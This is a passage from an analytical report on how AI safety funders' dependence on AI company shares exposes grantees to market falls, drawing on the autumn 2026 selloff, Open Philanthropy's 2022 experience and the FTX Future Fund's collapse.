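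Even at 5%, smoothing fails if the shares lose nearly all their value. If they fell 97%, to $30 million, the rule would set a budget of just over $40 million, more than the foundation would have. Smoothing can also fail when the shares still have value but can't be sold. A founder with $400 million of locked shares and no other money can't pay a $44 million budget until the lockup ends. Holding about $83 million in cash would cover the first two reduced budgets in the example.

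A smoothing rule is usually a policy, so trustees can change it when it becomes hard to follow. In one sample of university endowments, half revised their rules at least once, and about a quarter changed their spending policies in an average year. A grantee that wants to depend on the rule should ask the funder to write a minimum payment into the grant agreement.

### What funders give up

Funders can reasonably object that binding promises make it harder to respond to new information and can keep money going to weak projects. Suppose a funder promises ten groups $2 million each a year for three years, or $60 million in total. If two of the groups no longer look worth funding after one year, the funder still owes them $8 million, which it could have given to better projects if it had renewed grants annually.

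But a funder can protect a group from a fall in the share price without protecting it from the consequences of bad work. The grant agreement could let the funder stop paying if the group misses agreed goals or loses its key researchers, but not if the funder's assets fall. If the funder also promised each group six months' notice, dropping the two weak ones would cost $2 million instead of $8 million. A funder short of cash might use claims of poor performance as an excuse to stop paying, so both sides should agree on the goals in advance. For a large grant, an outside reviewer could decide whether the group has met them.

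It is hard to write goals for safety research, though. A group might abandon its original plan because it has found a better one, and a strict agreement could push it to finish work that is no longer needed. For such grants, a shorter commitment with a generous exit grant may work better than three years of detailed conditions.

Guarantees also shift losses from current grantees to future applicants. If the funder with $100 million of shares sets aside cash for its three years of promised grants and the rest falls 80%, it has only about $14 million left for new grants. Current grantees keep their full budgets, while next year's applicants may get nothing, even if some have better ideas. A funder could limit this by giving long guarantees only to groups that would suffer most from a sudden cut. A group with thirty staff and a five-year lease might need two years of guaranteed funding, while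 two researchers working from home could manage with one year and a few months' notice.

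## Would a fall in AI shares cut safety budgets when they are most needed?

Most falls in AI shares would probably cut safety budgets when they are most needed. Investors sold AI shares heavily this autumn because of interest rates, an election, a scandal and doubts about profits, none of which makes advanced AI much safer. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, some safety work could wait, but such a fall looks like the exception. Several of the largest safety funders own stakes in the AI industry, so they could all lose money in the same month.

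### The autumn 2026 fall

Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a record price on 6 October and had fallen 47.5% by 20 November, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Over the same weeks the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Nvidia's shares would have to rise about 90% from their 20 November price to return to the record.

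Much of the loss came on a few days. On 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which US voters backed limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 17 November because of a scandal and returned six days later. Nvidia's shares rose 30% that day, according to Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026). But on 4 December they fell 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and the Nasdaq ended the day about 12% below its October record.

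Anthropic went public during this period. The table shows its share price multiplied by the roughly 3 billion shares that the company, its founders and its staff have set aside or promised for charity.

| Date | Anthropic share price | Value of the promised shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 November (offer price) | $83.00 | $249bn |
| 19 November (first close) | $97.17 | $292bn |
| 20 November | $88.91 | $267bn |
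| 24 November | $81.91 | $246bn |
| 27 November | $91.88 | $276bn |
| 30 November | about $106 | $319bn |
| 3 December | $121.04 | $363bn |

The price also moved a lot within each day. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reports that it touched $115.10 soon after trading began and fell to $75.61 during 24 November. It then rose for six sessions in a row, gaining nearly 50%, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The promised shares gained about $117 billion in value in those six sessions, more than fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The engineer's matched gift of 4,000 shares in the earlier timeline rose in value from $328,000 to $484,000.

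Daily moves like these correspond to an annual volatility of roughly 120%. Nine trading days are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the 70% used in the earlier examples doesn't look too high.

The swings have hardly changed what grantees receive, because lockups still bar donors from selling most of their shares. But they have changed what safety groups can expect next year, and a group that made a hiring plan on 24 November would have made a very different one on 3 December. Funders who set their budgets once a year may not react until 2027. So although the autumn is good evidence of how AI shares behave, we can't learn much from it about how grants respond.

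In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the shares of AI-focused technology companies looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had risen. The head of the International Monetary Fund gave a similar warning the same day. Even after the autumn fall, the S&P 500 closed on 4 December 2026 about 8% higher than on the day of those warnings. Anthropic's shares cost more than eight times as much on 3 December as in its September 2025 funding round, and a donor who sold everything on the Bank's warning would have given up most of that gain. Official warnings are a decent reason to keep next year's grants in cash, but they are nearly useless for deciding when to sell.

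### Why investors sold

*英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%！发生了什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, listed four causes of the fall in AI shares that added to one another. Investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, Nvidia and other leading companies had troubles of their own, and people expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. Many investors also held the same popular shares and sold them at once. Associated Press' *AI rout continues as market exuberance fades* (2026) added that high rates make it harder to borrow for AI projects, and that Democratic victories in the midterms raised the chance of new regulation.

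Neither list includes a collapse in demand for AI chips. Bomey noted that Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue outlook and reported runaway demand in the week of its worst losses. The wider economy wasn't weak either, with US output growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Bomey's *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (2026).

The news of 4 December is a more plausible sign of slowing progress. Xinhua reported that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Its latest model, GPT-6.2, had met a muted response. But OpenAI's customers may have moved to rivals, and a model can be more capable than the last one without selling well. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described the deeper worry as whether AI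 can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment. Returns could fall short even if the models keep improving quickly.

Explanations like these deserve some scepticism, because reporters have to attribute a price move to something that happened that day. Nobody can say how much of Nvidia's 47.5% fall came from the scandal and how much from interest rates. But almost no one mentioned a stall in AI progress, which would be strange if it were the main cause.

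Index rules have even less to do with AI, but they can raise a safety group's future income and may explain some of Anthropic's recovery. The index company MSCI was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of November, which obliges many index funds to buy the shares. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering.

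### Does the need fall with the price?

A fall in share prices only hurts the cause badly if the need for safety work falls by less than the budget does. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, this becomes a simple ratio:

**value of an extra dollar = need ÷ budget**

Suppose a safety field spends $600 million a year, $400 million of it from AI shares. If the shares halve in value and donors cut their grants in proportion, the field has $400 million left. If the need is unchanged, an extra dollar then does 1.5 times as much good as before. The need would have to fall by a third for an extra dollar to do only as much good as it did before the shares fell.

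The table applies this to five possible causes. The changes in need are invented, and a reader who disagrees with one can multiply their own figure by 1.5 instead.

| Cause of the fall | Need afterwards (before = 1) | Value of an extra dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI progress stalls | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Regulation slows AI development | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Credit becomes tight | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| A scandal at one company | 1.0 | 1.5 |
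| Price competition between AI companies | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In the first row, safety funding falls at a fairly convenient time, because researchers would have longer to solve the hard problems and money saved for later would be less likely to arrive too late. But people would still use the existing models, and a pause might be the best chance to do slow research before progress resumed. Halving the need for funding may therefore be too large a reduction.

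Price competition is the most worrying case. If rivals sell similar models for less, customers use more AI while the companies earn less from it. PitchBook estimates that a thinner gross margin alone could reduce Anthropic's fair value by more than two thirds, with no loss of capability. Companies competing for customers may also spend less time testing a model before they release it.

Tight credit probably slows AI progress eventually, since companies borrow to build data centres. Fiona Cincotta of the broker StoneX told Reuters that slower construction could affect how fast Anthropic develops, as Dina reported. But the chips already installed keep running, and new data centres take a long time to build. The share price falls on the day of the news, while progress might slow a year or two later, and a safety group could lose its funding in between.

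If regulation causes the fall, the effect on the need for safety funding depends on the rule. A limit on training the most capable models could make the world safer while lowering AI share prices. A local ban on data centres might only move construction to another state. Safety groups that advise governments are also busiest when lawmakers are writing new rules, so their need for funding could easily rise.

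A scandal like Nvidia's has no obvious effect on the danger from AI. Bomey reported that the rating agency S&P Global warned on 25 November that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating because of doubts about the board's independence and the company's reliance on one person. Those doubts matter far more to lenders than to people who test models for dangerous abilities. A serious accident involving an AI system, however, would increase the need for safety work just as the shares fell.

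The best available evidence suggests that most falls in AI shares are not caused by stalls in AI progress. Dickens found a correlation of 0.17 between chip shares and AI benchmark scores. Squaring that figure shows that AI progress was associated with only about 3% of the movement in chip shares. Even a correlation of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the movement to other causes. Anthropic is a purer bet on AI than those chipmakers were, but the link would have to be far stronger for stalls to become the usual reason for a fall.

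Assume that a fall in AI shares has a one-in-four chance of coming from a stall in AI progress, which would halve the need for safety funding, and that the need is otherwise unchanged. The average need after a fall is then 87.5% of its previous level, and an extra dollar is worth about 1.3 times as much as before. The mission-correlated argument for holding AI shares assumes that prices and needs move together closely enough to offset this increase, but the reported causes of the autumn fall are evidence against that assumption.

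The best reply to this concern is that a deep fall in share prices would also slow the most dangerous work, because a lab that can't sell shares at a good price can't buy as many chips. This would be true even if the fall started with a scandal or a rise in interest rates. The effect would be strongest for a company that still has to raise a lot of money. It is weak for Anthropic at the moment, because its listing raised more than $93 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Anthropic could keep training models for some time after its shares crashed, but the crash would immediately reduce the value of its employees' donations.

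A slump could also make safety groups cheaper to run. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares, and a researcher whose shares have halved in value might be more willing to join a nonprofit. Layoffs would free up more people. A well-funded safety group could hire very well in such a year, which is another reason cash is worth more after a crash.

### Which funders are exposed

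It is fairly clear from public information where the funders' wealth came from, but much less clear what they hold now. A donor who sold shares years ago may now hold very different assets.

| Source of money | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Its main donors' fortune came from Facebook, and they moved an early Anthropic stake into a nonprofit | How much of their wealth is still in technology shares |
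| Jaan Tallinn | He was one of Anthropic's first investors | The present size of his Anthropic stake and of his other holdings |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares and rights to more shares made up practically all of its $167 billion at the end of 2025 | How quickly it could sell them, and at what price |
| Anthropic staff | They have pledged about 240 million shares, which the company matches | How much will go to AI safety, and what else they own |
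| Safety teams inside AI companies | Anthropic does its safety research as part of the business | How far their budgets follow revenue or the share price |

Coefficient Giving matters most in the short run because it already funds much of the field. It scaled back some of its plans when technology shares fell in 2022, and its Anthropic stake adds a second technology holding to its Meta holding. If Meta and Anthropic shares fell together, the field's largest funder and its most promising new donors would be poorer in the same year.

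Tallinn has deliberately tied his giving to an asset price. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised grants worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. His overview of his 2024 giving puts that year's minimum at $42 million, and he gave $51 million. The minimum drops in a crypto crash, however, and investors often sell cryptocurrencies and technology shares at the same time, so funding tied to ether provides less diversification than it appears to.

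The OpenAI Foundation is the most concentrated of these funders, but its current grants may be among the safest. It has committed about $1 billion in recent months. If its holdings fell by 90%, they would still be worth almost $17 billion, many times those commitments, so it would have no financial need to cut grants. If it had cash or could find buyers for its shares, it could even increase grants while others were cutting, though its board might not choose to.

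Anthropic's employees, by contrast, have pledged a large part of what they own, can't sell most of their shares yet, and depend on the same company for their salaries. Their giving should be the most sensitive to a fall in AI shares, though this is an inference from their finances that no one has yet observed. Few of them have had the chance to give on this scale before.

The labs' own safety teams don't depend on grants. A bad month on the stock market won't stop their work, but a year of weak revenue could lead a company to move people and computing power from safety to products that sell. This risk is most worth watching at OpenAI, which has missed its revenue target and has no money from a stock market listing to cover a shortfall. A company might still protect its safety work because regulators expect it or customers pay for reliable models. Cuts to the labs' safety work are therefore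 plausible, but any estimate of their size would be a guess.

Governments are the main source of safety funding that doesn't come from AI shares. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Tax receipts also fall in a recession, but a government doesn't have to cut a small institute's budget because Anthropic's shares have fallen.

### Two funders, one industry

For a safety group, two funders are safer than one only to the extent that they don't lose money together. Correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. At 0 the two funders' assets move independently, and at 1 they always move in step. If two funders provide equal amounts, and each one's assets have the same volatility, the volatility of the total is:

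**total volatility = σ × √((1 + ρ) / 2)**

Here σ is the volatility of each funder's assets and ρ is the correlation between them. If σ is 60%, the two funders' combined assets have a volatility of about 42% when the funders are independent (60% × √0.5) and about 57% when the correlation is 0.8 (60% × √0.9). Adding the second funder therefore lowers volatility by almost a third in the first case but only a twentieth in the second.

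More funders don't help much if they own the same kind of thing. For n equal funders:

**total volatility = σ × √((1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n)**

With ten independent funders, the volatility would fall to 19%. At a correlation of 0.8, it would still be 54% with ten funders, barely below the figure for two. A safety group that spends a year finding eight more donors at AI companies gains useful protection against one of them losing interest, but very little against a crash.

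When two funders' assets are correlated, both are more likely to lose heavily in the same year, which leaves a group with no other funder to ask. On the assumptions of the earlier lockup example, but with 60% volatility and no expected gain, each funder has about a 20% chance of losing more than half its assets in a year. The chance that both do so in the same year is about 4% if their returns are independent and about 13% if the correlation is 0.8.

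Anthropic's recent share price moves give mixed evidence on whether 0.8 is realistic. On 20 November Anthropic fell 8.5% as Nvidia fell 14%, which looks like one industry moving together. But when Nvidia jumped 30% the following Monday, Anthropic slipped by about 1.5%. On 25 November Anthropic rose 1% while Amazon fell 3% and Oracle 5%, Deutscher reported. Anthropic then rose 11% on 27 November and 16% on 30 November. Stock indexes also rose on both days, but by much less, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

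These few days suggest a correlation well below 0.8 between Anthropic and the companies that sell chips and computing power. That makes some sense, because cheap chips hurt Nvidia and help Anthropic. But a newly listed share is a poor basis for measuring correlation, because index funds are buying it and insiders are waiting to sell. Correlations between shares also tend to rise in a crash, when investors sell whatever they can. A safety group should therefore plan for a higher correlation than the one measured in calm weeks.

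The valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic could sometimes move in opposite directions. If OpenAI missed its revenue target because customers preferred Claude, the OpenAI Foundation would get poorer while donors who hold Anthropic shares got richer, so a group funded by both would have a partial hedge. A price war or a fall in demand for AI would hurt both companies. A grantee can still reduce its risk somewhat by preferring one funder from each company to two from the same one.

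### Giving after 2000 and 2008

US foundations as a whole cut their grants only slightly in the last two big market falls. Their assets fell by roughly a tenth between 2000 and 2002, but the Foundation Center, which used to compile statistics on American foundations, counted about $30 billion of grants in each year from 2001 to 2003. In 2008 their assets fell about 17%, from $682 billion to $565 billion, and grants fell only about 2% the next year, from $46.8 billion to $45.8 billion.

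One reason is that many foundations base their spending on the average value of their assets over several years, as in the smoothing rule described earlier. Some also decided to spend more than usual because their grantees were in trouble. And new foundations kept opening, so total spending can stay flat even when individual foundations make deep cuts.

Donors of all kinds did worse. *Charitable Giving and the Great Recession* (Reich and Wimer, 2012) found that total US giving fell by about 7% in 2008 and another 6% in 2009, after inflation. Most of that total comes from living people, who have mortgages and jobs to worry about. An Anthropic employee with a donor-advised fund falls between the two groups. The money already in the account is protected from the donor's own financial troubles, but the donor may hold it back in a bad year, and future gifts depend on their finances.

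These figures are reassuring about foundations with a mixture of shares and bonds, but much less so for AI safety. A 17% fall in assets is much smaller than Nvidia's fall over six weeks, and a funder with most of its wealth in one company can't rely on bonds to pay this year's grants. A food charity in 2009 could also turn to thousands of small donors, while many safety groups have only a handful of large ones. I would expect the OpenAI Foundation's giving to stay about as steady as these foundations' did, because it spends so little of what it has. I would expect giving by employees whose savings had just halved to be far less steady.

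### Data that would settle the question

The first missing piece of information is what funders hold. Safety groups would learn a lot if each large funder published the percentage of its assets in AI companies, in other technology shares and in cash, even without the amounts. Private foundations list their investments in annual tax returns, but the returns for 2026 mostly won't appear until well into 2027. Charities that run donor-advised funds report only totals across all their accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic stock is in safety donors' accounts.

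Dated grant records would show whether budgets follow share prices. It would be useful to compare what funders planned before 6 October with what they commit in the first half of 2027, along with the hiring plans of the groups they support. Total payments are a poor substitute, because money paid in January may have been committed the previous summer. Comparing funders who hold many AI shares with funders who hold few would also help. If both kinds of funder cut their safety grants equally, the cause is probably something other than share prices.

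The need for safety work is harder to measure. Benchmark scores, forecasts of when AI will match human experts, and counts of serious incidents each measure part of it, and none depends on the stock market. Someone could compare these with an index of AI shares over several years to see whether they fall together. A single crash would provide only one observation, but it would still be informative if models kept improving throughout.

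## What happened to Open Philanthropy when Meta and Asana shares fell

Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (2023) that the money behind Open Philanthropy lost almost half its value in 2022, but that the organisation recommended more grants that year than in any previous year. It had planned to give a lot more. The fall in share prices slowed most grantees' growth but did not reduce their grants.

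### The couple, the foundation and the adviser

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna own the wealth and move part of it into Good Ventures, their private grantmaking foundation. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, employed the people who investigated charities and recommended grants to Good Ventures. The foundation has no full-time staff, according to the OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Its officers and directors, including the couple, work about an hour a week without pay.

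A grant could shrink because Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's shares fell, or because the couple turned down a recommendation from Open Philanthropy. They turned down some recommendations in 2024, while their wealth was growing.

Moskovitz co-founded both Facebook, now called Meta, and Asana, a work-management software company that he was running in 2022. Meta's shares fell by about three quarters between their peak in September 2021 and their low in November 2022. Asana's fell about 90% from their November 2021 peak to the end of 2022. In September 2022, Moskovitz bought another $350 million of Asana shares from the company, which increased his exposure while the price was falling.

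Outsiders don't know how much of the couple's wealth was in each company. Meta publishes the holdings of its executives, directors and very large shareholders, but Moskovitz left the company in 2008. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, wrote in November 2022 that Meta was a smaller part of the portfolio than some people assumed.

Over the calendar year, Meta fell 64% and Asana more than 80%. If the couple's shares in the two companies lost 70% between them and everything else lost 10% to 20%, Meta and Asana must have made up around 60% of the total at the start of the year for it to fall by almost half. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation ignores money that left as grants, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 70%.

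### How Good Ventures' own assets held up

The foundation lost much less than the couple did. The table uses tax data from ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. The investment column is the change in net assets, minus gifts received, plus grants and other expenses.

| Year to June | Assets at year end | Gifts received | Investment gain or loss | Paid out for charity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
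| 2021 | $4.38bn | $270m | +$964m | $168m |
| 2022 | $4.00bn | $170m | −$198m | $344m |
| 2023 | $5.86bn | $1,911m | +$314m | $338m |
| 2024 | $7.94bn | $801m | +$1,688m | $377m |

Good Ventures lost about 5% on its investments in the year to June 2022. The real loss was probably bigger, because more than half of its assets were in private funds and similar investments, whose managers are slow to report falls in value. Its investments still did far better than Meta or Asana shares.

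Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the following year lists what the foundation owned at the end of June 2023.

| Type of asset | Value | Part of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company shares | $2.41bn | 41% |
| Private equity, venture capital and private credit | $1.46bn | 25% |
| Hedge funds, real assets and other investments | $0.88bn | 15% |
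| Government and corporate bonds | $0.73bn | 12% |
| Cash and short-term savings | $0.38bn | 7% |

Good Ventures held only $38 million of Asana stock, or 0.6% of its assets, and no Meta shares directly. But it held $1.1 billion of stock in Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Adding Amazon and ten smaller chip and data-centre companies brings its AI holdings to about $1.5 billion, a quarter of its assets.

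The foundation's Nvidia shares probably explain much of its large gain in the next year, when Nvidia's price nearly tripled. If it kept its $278 million of Nvidia stock throughout that year, it made over $500 million on the holding. It may have sold some or all of the stock since then. If it hasn't sold any, it lost money this autumn for the same reason as many of its grantees' other funders.

### The $1.9 billion gift of June 2023

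On 15 June 2023, Moskovitz gave Good Ventures $1.9 billion of listed securities. The foundation's return doesn't name them, but it shows that the foundation sold about $2.0 billion of listed securities during the year, with a cost basis of $235 million. All the company shares it owned at the start of the year were worth $881 million, so at least half of the $1.78 billion gain must have come from the gift. The foundation therefore sold a large part of the gift, and probably nearly all of it, within about two weeks of receiving it.

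Such a low cost basis suggests the shares were founder's stock, most likely in Meta. If so, the same block would have been worth about $600 million at Meta's low in November, before the share price roughly tripled.

The couple could wait because Good Ventures already had billions of dollars in other assets to pay for grants. A donor with only Meta shares would have had to sell some at the bottom or stop giving. The couple were also lucky that waiting worked. Asana's shares had barely recovered by then, and a donor who relied on them would have had serious trouble funding the next year's grants.

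Good Ventures paid little tax on the sales because private foundations owe 1.39% on their investment income, or about $25 million on a gain of that size. The gift and the quick sale fit the advice in the case for selling early.

### Karnofsky and Moskovitz on the wealth estimates

In November 2022, Karnofsky warned that public reports of Moskovitz's fortune gave a "substantially understated picture" of the money available, partly because they left out assets already in foundations. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate was pretty close, though it missed about $3 billion of foundation assets, and that Forbes's figure was around half of Bloomberg's.

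They disagreed less than it seems, since both thought the rankings omitted the foundation money. The tax data support them, as Good Ventures had $4.0 billion in June 2022. If Moskovitz was right about Bloomberg, a grantee who relied on Forbes would have seen less than half of the true total. How misleading Bloomberg was depends on the size of the rest of the fortune. Missing $3 billion makes an estimate of $10 billion 23% too low and an estimate of $20 billion 13% too low.

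### The budget for 2022

Early in 2022, Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its grants that year and triple them by 2025. It tentatively set aside $500 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on health in poor countries. Midway through the year, after share prices had fallen, it raised the amount of good per dollar it required from its global health and wellbeing spending and reduced the GiveWell allocation to $350 million.

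| | 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Actual 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All recommended grants | about $400m | about $800m | over $650m |
| GiveWell's charities | $300m | $500m | $350m |

The cut to GiveWell's charities was about as large as the whole shortfall against the plan, though the totals are too rough for an exact comparison. Those charities still got $50 million more than in 2021, but one that had already hired staff based on the $500 million figure would have been short of money.

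Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its staff in the year after it published its plans. It expected to recommend over $700 million in 2023, a rise of less than 10%, and it dropped its goal for 2025, which would have been about $1.2 billion. The lasting damage was probably the loss of grants it would have made in a better market, because grantees can't see or complain about those.

### Separating the market fall from FTX

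FTX was still operating in mid-2022, so its collapse can't explain the smaller GiveWell allocation. When the exchange failed in November, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, a category that covers AI risk, pandemics and building the effective altruism community. Karnofsky hoped the pause would last about a month. Open Philanthropy kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants.

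None of the money Open Philanthropy directed was invested in FTX, but FTX's foundation had become a major funder of the same groups, many of which would now need another funder. Karnofsky also cited the fall in the couple's assets and the growing rate of longtermist spending as reasons to be more selective. The timing suggests that FTX's collapse triggered the pause, but the market fall had left Open Philanthropy with less money to respond.

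To see how the two shocks combine, suppose a funder has $200 million for the year and receives $250 million of proposals it would like to fund.

| | Money available | Good proposals | Part it can fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | $200m | $250m | 80% |
| Its shares fall | $150m | $250m | 60% |
| Another funder collapses | $200m | $350m | 57% |
| Both happen | $150m | $350m | 43% |

Applicants would find it hard to tell the middle two cases apart, because the funder rejects a similar proportion of proposals in each. A funder with safer investments can avoid the first loss but not the second.

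AI safety groups still received substantial sums. In the year to June 2023, which included the pause, Good Ventures paid $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and $17.9 million to Georgetown University for a centre that studies security and emerging technology. The foundation may have agreed to some of this before November, so the payments don't show that new applicants could get money easily.

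### Why grants rose anyway

In late 2022, the forecaster Nuño Sempere compared Open Philanthropy's yearly funding with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's wealth and found little correlation. This is good evidence against the idea that grants halve when the value of a donor's shares halves, but weaker evidence that share prices don't matter. The comparison covers only about a decade, and Open Philanthropy was expanding from almost nothing for most of it, so spending could rise in a bad year just because the organisation had more staff and experience.

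Open Philanthropy recommended about 19% less in 2022 than it had planned, while the assets behind it fell by almost half. The market fall clearly reduced its giving, but proportionally much less than it reduced those assets.

Open Philanthropy's grants rose by over 60% as assets nearly halved, so yearly grants as a fraction of year-end assets roughly tripled. Moskovitz and Tuna could release a larger share of their reduced wealth because they had been giving slowly for people who planned to spend nearly everything in their lifetimes. A funder that already gives away 20% of its assets a year couldn't sustain triple that rate for long after a crash.

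The 2022 total also makes that year look slightly better than it was. It apparently included a $150 million contest to support other funders' programmes, which Open Philanthropy called a novel experiment. Without the contest, the total would have been around $500 million. Some grants also drew on earlier budgets, including $48.8 million for water treatment in Malawi, which came from the 2021 allocation.

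Payments show a clearer slowdown than recommendations do. Good Ventures doubled its payments in the year to June 2022, then paid slightly less the next year, according to ProPublica. Timing could partly explain the slowdown, and these figures cover only the foundation, not every route by which the couple give. The OECD's figure for the foundation's international development funding shows little sign of the crash. It doubled after inflation in calendar 2022, to $211.5 million.

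US law would have allowed a much deeper cut. Good Ventures Foundation distributed $338 million for the year to June 2023, but the payout rule required only about $197 million. The foundation could have legally cut its payments by over 40% that year, so the rule gave grantees little protection.

### The exits of 2024

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a few smaller causes and, by default, wouldn't expand into new ones in the near term. The exits affected less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its leaders were stretched too thin across so many causes and wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time to follow. The foundation made the decision, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

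A fall in share prices does not explain this well. The foundation's assets grew 35% in the year to June 2024, to a record $7.9 billion, and it still planned to increase its total giving. Moskovitz's comments at the time also support the official account. He described energy, attention and political influence as scarcer than money, and was reluctant to keep defending grants he had doubts about.

For a grantee, losing a funder that drops its cause can be worse than a crash in the funder's shares. In 2022, GiveWell's charities got less than planned but more than the year before. In 2024, a group working on a cause that Good Ventures dropped could lose its largest funder completely, even though the sums were small for Good Ventures. The areas Good Ventures declined to fund included research on the possible moral standing of AI systems.

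These groups needed a second funder with different opinions, even if it owned the same shares as the first. Selling Meta shares earlier wouldn't have protected them. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, and began putting more effort into advising other donors. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding research on the moral standing of AI systems, but a small organisation could easily have closed by then.

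### What the couple own in 2026

The couple's early Anthropic stake is now the biggest unknown. Pollard reported that they transferred it to a nonprofit in 2025, but they haven't disclosed which one. The stake's size isn't public either, so it could be a minor holding or the largest single asset behind Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic's share price rose 15-fold between March 2025 and its listing, so a stake worth about $540 million at the start would have been worth as much, at the listing price, as everything Good Ventures owned in June 2024.

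The transfer should make it harder for the couple to change their minds about giving the money away. It doesn't reduce the price risk, because the nonprofit now owns the same shares. If it hasn't sold or hedged them, it faces the same risk the couple faced with Meta in 2021, but with a company whose value depends much more on AI.

The other available figures are out of date. The foundation's itemised list of investments is from June 2023, and the newest totals on ProPublica are for June 2024. Neither covers the couple's personal holdings, including any Meta or Asana stock they still own. Most nonprofits, unlike private foundations, don't have to list their investments, so the Anthropic stake may not be disclosed even in the 2025 and 2026 tax returns.

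## What happened to grantees when FTX collapsed

The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of AI safety groups, opened to applicants on 28 February 2022. Its staff resigned on 10 November, a day before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, filed for bankruptcy. Some grantees never received the money the fund had promised them. Others had already spent theirs and had to worry about paying it back.

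### The wealth behind the fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was the main source of the FTX Future Fund's money, according to the fund's launch announcement. Most of his fortune was his stakes in FTX and in Alameda Research, a trading firm he had founded earlier. Both companies were private. Investors had given FTX a headline valuation of $32 billion in January 2022.

Alameda's assets were even harder to turn into cash. A leaked balance sheet for June 2022 listed $14.6 billion of assets, including about $5.8 billion of FTT, a token created by FTX. That was more than the quoted value of all the FTT then in circulation, so Alameda could never have sold its tokens near the quoted price. It also had large debts. Fortune (2023) reported that Genesis, a crypto lender, had at one point lent it more than $8 billion.

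On 6 November, the rival exchange Binance announced that it would sell its FTT, and the token lost most of its value within three days. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the exchange couldn't pay them because Alameda had been using their deposits. The run exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

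The administrators who took over the bankrupt companies had similar trouble selling some of the other tokens. In 2024 they agreed to sell a holding of BIT tokens to the exchange Bybit for about $53 million. The settlement described the tokens as "illiquid and difficult-to-monetize", CoinDesk (2024) reported.

### What the fund gave and promised

The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. It had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed breakdown, covering the first four months.

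| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34m |
| Pandemics and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30m |
| AI | 76 | $20m |
| Everything else | 95 | about $48m |
| **Total** | **262** | **$132m** |

AI received about 15% of the money. The largest AI grants included $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. By August, the fund had probably given AI safety projects about $32 million. Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in the whole of 2023, so for a few months the two funded AI safety on a similar scale.

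The Future Fund moved quickly. It gave applicants three weeks to respond to its open call, received more than 1,700 proposals and funded 69 of them. It also gave over 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each to make grants on its behalf, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It approved one grant within a day so that a law student could work on biosecurity policy instead of accepting a job at a law firm.

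Beckstead and colleagues presented that case as a success for fast grantmaking, and it may well have been. But someone who turns down a job because of a grant is relying on the funder to stay solvent. A grantee with three days to decide can't investigate a private crypto exchange, and apparently the professional investors who had valued FTX at $32 billion couldn't either.

### Unpaid promises and spent money

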